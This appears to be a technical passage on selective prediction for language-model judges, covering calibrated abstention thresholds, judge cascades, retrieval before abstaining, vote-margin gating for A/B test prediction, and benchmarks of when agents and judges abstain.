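*Selective prediction* means letting a system decide some cases and abstain on the rest. We can judge it by its coverage, which is the share of cases it decides, and its error rate on those cases. In the earlier set of 100 essay pairs with known answers, the model was 95 percent confident on 30 pairs and wrong on 6 of them. Deciding only those pairs would give 30 percent coverage and a 20 percent error rate. Adding the 30 pairs with 80 percent confidence would raise coverage to 60 percent and the error rate to 25 percent. Deciding every pair would give an error rate of 33 percent. A *risk–coverage curve* plots these error rates against coverage.

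The curve depends only on how the confidence score ranks the cases, so temperature scaling would not change it. The cost rule needs calibrated probabilities, but a threshold chosen from labelled cases needs only a score that tends to be higher for right answers than wrong answers.

### Setting a threshold from labelled cases

Suppose the teacher wants the model to disagree with human graders on at most 10 percent (α) of the pairs it decides, and accepts a 5 percent chance (δ) that the chosen threshold will break this limit. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses a four-step procedure to choose the threshold.

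1. Draw a random sample of the pairs the model will face, say 500, and have people label them. Record the model's verdict and margin for each pair.
2. List the possible thresholds in advance, from the strictest to the loosest.
3. At each threshold, count the decided pairs and the errors among them. Then find the highest true error rate that would still produce so few errors at least 5 percent of the time. This is an upper bound on the error rate.
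4. Work down the list for as long as the upper bound is at most α, and keep the last threshold that passes.

The table shows invented results for the teacher's 500 pairs.

| Smallest margin decided | Pairs decided | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 320 | 28 | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| 0 | 500 | 75 | 15.0% | 17.9% |

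The teacher should use a margin of 2, which gives 40 percent coverage. A margin of 1 also has an observed error rate below 10 percent, but 320 pairs are too few to rule out a true rate above the limit. Even with no errors, it takes 29 decided pairs to certify a limit of 10 percent and 59 to certify 5 percent.

The fixed order matters because trying every threshold and keeping the best would give the teacher several chances to accept a bad threshold by luck. When the teacher stops at the first failure, the procedure can go wrong only if the first threshold that truly breaks the limit passes its test, which has probability at most δ.

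Jung and colleagues also tried choosing the threshold from the observed error rate alone, without the upper bound. When GPT-4-turbo compared summaries, this met their target of 90 percent agreement with people in only 47.5 percent of 1,000 random splits of the data.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) offers a weaker guarantee in exchange for more coverage. Its rule accepts a threshold if the number of errors is at most one less than α times the number of decided cases. At a margin of 1, the teacher has 28 errors and the rule permits up to 31, so it would allow 64 percent coverage instead of 40. But the rule limits the error rate only on average over many possible calibration sets. In tests with α at 10 percent, the average error rate was between 9.7 and 9.9 percent, so many individual splits could have exceeded the limit.

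### Borderline cases and changing inputs

Both guarantees apply to the decided cases as a whole. In the table, 120 pairs have margins between 1 and 2, and the model got 16 of them wrong, or 13 percent. The *SCOPE* rule would still decide these pairs, because the easy pairs keep the overall error rate below 10 percent. The same averaging could hide a high error rate on essays about one subject or by one group of students. To limit errors within such a group, the teacher would need enough labelled cases from that group.

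The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the labelled ones. Suppose the share of decided pairs with margins between 2 and 3 rises from a half to nine tenths. If the error rate at each margin stays the same, the overall error rate rises only from 6 to 8.4 percent. The greater danger is that the error rate at a given margin changes, as it did at a given confidence after the small edits to French spelling. A new model version, prompt or temperature could have the same effect, so each calls for a new calibration.

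To test one kind of change, Jung and colleagues calibrated the method on answers from some chatbots and evaluated it on answers from others. It still met its target in more than 90 percent of splits, with slightly lower coverage. The change was fairly mild, since both sets of answers came from the same collection of user conversations.

### Cascades of judges

In a *cascade*, a cheap judge evaluates each case first, and cases where its confidence is too low go to a stronger judge. Jung and colleagues used Mistral 7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4-turbo, all now old models. Each judge had its own calibrated confidence threshold, and the system abstained if the last judge's confidence was also too low.

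One test of the cascade used pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better answer. GPT-4-turbo agreed with people 77.8 percent of the time when it decided every pair. With a target of 80 percent agreement, the cascade decided 77.6 percent of the pairs, agreed with people on 80.2 percent of those, and cost about a fifth as much.

To score confidence, Jung and colleagues prompted each judge up to five times, with different examples of human verdicts each time, and averaged the probabilities, a method they call *simulated annotators*. With a target of 85 percent agreement, using five prompts instead of one raised coverage only from 60.9 to 63.2 percent and more than quadrupled the cost.

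Imitating people may contribute less to the improvement in ranking than the name "simulated annotators" suggests. On one dataset, the chance that GPT-4-turbo's confidence ranked a right verdict above a wrong one rose from 0.64 with a single token probability to 0.72 with simulated annotators. It was still 0.71 when the researchers replaced the human verdicts in the examples with random ones, so most of the gain there seems to come from averaging over varied prompts. On the summaries, however, random verdicts gave almost none of the gain in ranking.

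The cascade tended to abstain on pairs where people disagreed more. On average, 81.5 percent of annotators sided with the majority on the pairs it left undecided, compared with 90.2 percent on the pairs it decided. If three to five people voted at random, an average of 69 to 75 percent would side with the majority, so many of the undecided pairs still had an answer that most people preferred.

### Retrieving evidence before abstaining

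If a judge is unsure because it lacks a fact, looking the fact up may be better than abstaining. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad) tested this in August 2026 with four small open models that judged whether answers to factual questions were correct. If a judge's uncertainty was above a first threshold, the system searched the web, added the top three results to the prompt and asked the judge again. If the uncertainty was then above a second threshold, the system abstained.

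The table shows coverage for answers written by Qwen3-8B, with a 20 percent limit on errors.

| Questions | Judge | Coverage without search | Coverage with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-14B | 87% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 85% |
| Natural Questions | Qwen3-8B | 7% | 82% |
| Natural Questions | Qwen3-4B | 1% | 14% |

A 20 percent limit is loose. With a 5 percent limit, coverage never exceeded 21 percent, and on Natural Questions it was almost zero for every judge. Searching also made the judges less certain in 14 to 29 percent of cases, so the second threshold is needed.

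The average error rate stayed within the limit in every configuration, but two features of the study weaken the guarantee. First, the main labels came from another language model, which compared each answer with a reference answer, so an "error" is a disagreement with that model. Second, the guarantee applies to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, whereas the main method searches all pairs for the one with the most coverage. Badshah and colleagues also report a version that corrects for the search by dividing δ by the number of pairs, which is a million if each threshold has 1,000 possible values. Certifying a 20 percent limit then takes at least 76 decided cases with no errors, instead of 14.

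Search results change over time, so the researchers repeated the searches for two sets of questions about three months later. Many of the pages were different, but the old thresholds still kept average errors within the limit. On HotpotQA with the 20 percent limit, the error rate stayed at 18 percent and coverage fell from 74 to 72 percent.

### Shortlisting before choosing

With many options, even a good answer may get a low probability, because similar answers share the total. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* that stricter confidence thresholds often failed to improve agreement with people in such cases. When they compared pairs of thresholds for Qwen2.5-72B on summaries, the stricter threshold gave lower agreement in 14 percent of comparisons with five options and 34 percent with 20.

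Li and colleagues' August 2026 method has two stages. The first uses labelled cases to find a number k such that the answer people prefer is among the judge's top k at least 90 percent of the time. The second picks the leading answer on this shortlist if its lead over the runner-up exceeds a calibrated threshold. Otherwise the system abstains or escalates. If the second stage is right at least 90 percent of the time when the shortlist contains the preferred answer, overall agreement should be at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. The 81 percent figure also assumes that the shortlist does not miss the preferred answer more often as the required lead increases, which Li and colleagues support with data but do not prove.

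Choosing among ten summaries, the open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with people 58 percent of the time when it decided every case. With the two-stage method, it decided 70 percent of cases and agreed with people on 89 percent of those. A cascade of three models raised the share of cases decided to 81 percent.

The comparison with ordinary thresholds is less convincing. Li and colleagues report that ordinary thresholds met the 81 percent target in only 48 to 79 percent of random splits, which they attribute to agreement not rising steadily with confidence. In theory, this should reduce coverage without breaking the guarantee, because testing thresholds in a fixed order remains valid. Some of the figures also conflict. For Llama 3 8B on Chatbot Arena, ordinary thresholds gave average agreement of 74 percent with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. With that average and spread, no more than about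 13 percent of splits could have reached 81 percent, but the reported success rate is 47.6 percent.

### Predicting A/B tests by vote margin

In an *A/B test*, a company shows two versions of a web page to randomly chosen visitors and measures which does better. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (June 2026), Dooskin tested whether Gemini 3 Flash could predict the winner from screenshots. Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells a product based on such predictions, but the paper reports many negative results.

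The model voted 16 to 20 times on each test, with the order of the screenshots balanced. The vote margin here is the difference between the two vote counts divided by their total, so a 16–4 split has a margin of 0.6. The system named a winner only if the margin reached a chosen threshold, or *gate*. Dooskin measured success with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table gives 95 percent intervals in brackets. The last column covers only A/B tests with statistically significant results, because 44 percent of the recorded winners came from tests without them.

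| Gate | Coverage | Kappa, all tests | Kappa, significant tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.141 (0.034 to 0.245) | 0.108 (−0.049 to 0.264) |
| Margin of at least 0.6 | 49% | 0.294 (0.112 to 0.470) | 0.311 (0.025 to 0.555) |
| Margin of at least 0.8 | 38% | 0.301 (0.080 to 0.504) | 0.267 (−0.045 to 0.556) |
| Unanimous | 25% | 0.268 (0.011 to 0.515) | 0.165 (−0.151 to 0.492) |

Kappa doubled at the 0.6 gate, but the intervals with and without the gate overlap widely. If larger vote margins meant better predictions, kappa should have kept rising as the gate tightened, but it did not. Dooskin also cautions that 0.6 was one of four gates examined after the results were known. The best of several noisy estimates tends to look better than it is, so Dooskin classes the finding as exploratory.

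A planned check on 109 other tests used the unanimous gate, which Dooskin had fixed before settling on the 0.6 gate. The model predicted a winner in 33 of them, with 75.8 percent accuracy and a kappa of −0.100 (interval −0.200 to 0.000). Always picking the new version of the page would have been 93.9 percent accurate. The original version won only two of the 33 tests, and the model got both wrong. Dooskin calls the check inconclusive because a reliable one would need about 140 such predictions. The 0.6 gate has not been checked on new data.

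In all 31 tests where two separate runs of the model were each unanimous, both runs gave the same verdict. Dooskin estimates that 16 votes from one model are worth only about two independent ones. Agreement was also a poor guide to accuracy among fifteen professionals who ran such tests for a living. They agreed with one another fairly well (a kappa of 0.53) but predicted the results of 50 tests no better than chance (−0.03, interval −0.24 to 0.17).

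### Whether models abstain when they should

All these methods abstain on the model's behalf, but a model can also decide for itself not to answer or act. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with *agents*, language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. It contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should complete one task but refuse or ask for clarification on the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a missing instruction or a contradiction between two records. A pair counts only if the agent handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

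The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5 percent of pairs correctly, and the average was 45.7 percent. The models acted correctly on 80.6 percent of the tasks they should have completed and abstained correctly on 59.1 percent of the others. If these abilities were independent, the models would handle about 48 percent of pairs correctly (0.806 × 0.591), which is close to the actual average. Being good at a task therefore did not make a model better at recognising when to abstain. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that abstained correctly more often than it acted correctly.

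On average, models handled 67 percent of pairs correctly when the agent lacked a necessary tool, but only 28 percent when the evidence conflicted. They were no more careful when a mistake would change something in the environment. Several cancelled a flight before detecting the contradiction in the rebooking instructions, so checking the final message for a refusal would have missed the cancellation. In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74 percent of the failures came after a tool had returned the relevant information. Each model attempted each task only once, so the study doesn't show how many of these decisions would change on a second run.

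Judges also underuse verdicts that avoid taking a side. When Xu cut the fact-checking prompt to the names of the four possible verdicts, without explaining "conflicting" or giving examples, the four judges took a side on 59 to 64 percent of claims with conflicting evidence, up from 21 to 48 percent. The judges also took sides on claims with too little evidence. On a second dataset, three of the four took sides more often on these claims than on claims with conflicting evidence.

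The judges' failure to notice the conflict explains only part of this. In another version of the test, the judges first listed the evidence for and against each claim. GPT-5.6 Terra then took a side on 27 claims with conflicting evidence, and for 18 of them it had listed evidence for the other side.

Models have similar trouble with "none of the above". *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* gave four models matching problems, such as pairing people so that no two would both prefer each other to their assigned partners, and had them choose from several proposed solutions. The models never chose "none of the above" when a solution was valid, but they chose it too rarely when none was. The wrong solutions they chose nearly always met a weaker version of the requirement.

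When the models had to construct a solution themselves, they made the opposite error. Letting them report that no solution existed helped them recognise impossible problems, but they also began to reject solvable ones. Tests of an option to abstain therefore need to include both solvable and impossible problems.

### Comparing the signals

In *SCOPE*, Badshah and colleagues compared several confidence signals by having the same judges choose one answer from each pair. The table shows how often each signal ranked a right verdict above a wrong one when Qwen2.5-14B was the judge, with 0.5 being chance.

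| Signal | Passes per pair | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, one order | 1 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Token probability, averaged over both orders | 2 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Whether the verdicts in both orders agree | 2 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Votes of five simulated annotators | 5 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Confidence stated in words | 1, plus a question | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

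Averaging over both orders worked best and takes only two passes, but it requires access to token probabilities. It also pulls biased judgments towards an even split, so a judge with a strong position bias may abstain unnecessarily.

Simulated annotators did worse here than a single token probability, although they did better in the study by Jung and colleagues. One likely reason is that this version counted votes instead of averaging probabilities, and five votes can show only three levels of agreement. Stated confidence was useless for these judges, though it separated right from wrong answers well in the small trivia test described earlier. Token probabilities also fail when a judge writes its reasoning first. Xu examined 279 such verdicts from one model, and the chosen verdict's probability was never below 0.9999. "Conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely tokens in any of the 57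 cases where that model wrongly took a side.

Disagreement within a panel can replace a confidence score. Xu's earlier panel of three judges took a side on 18.7 percent of the claims with conflicting evidence. Requiring average confidence of at least 90 percent reduced this to 10.7 percent, and answering "conflicting" whenever any one judge gave that answer reduced it to 10.0 percent. Both rules also reduced the share of one-sided claims that the panel judged correctly, from 78 percent to 65 percent with the confidence threshold and 67 percent with the any-judge rule.

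Collecting repeated votes costs more than reading a token probability, but small panels can keep most of the benefit. Dooskin estimates that nine votes with a gate of 0.6 would give 46 percent coverage and a kappa of 0.264, at about half the cost of the full panel. A model that cost 2.8 times as much per vote did not predict the winners any better.

None of these signals makes a close verdict more accurate. On MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B was wrong on 26 percent of pairs when it decided all of them. With its error rate limited to 20 percent, it decided 80 percent of the pairs, so it must have been wrong on about half of the remaining pairs when it decided everything. The signal picked out pairs on which the judge was close to guessing, and deciding those well takes new evidence, a stronger judge or a person.

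These tests mostly leave out the closest cases. The *SCOPE* study removed every pair that people had called a tie, as did Jung and colleagues when they compared confidence signals. Jung and colleagues also used one dataset that kept ties as a possible verdict, and there GPT-4-turbo agreed with people only 63.2 percent of the time when it judged every case without abstaining.
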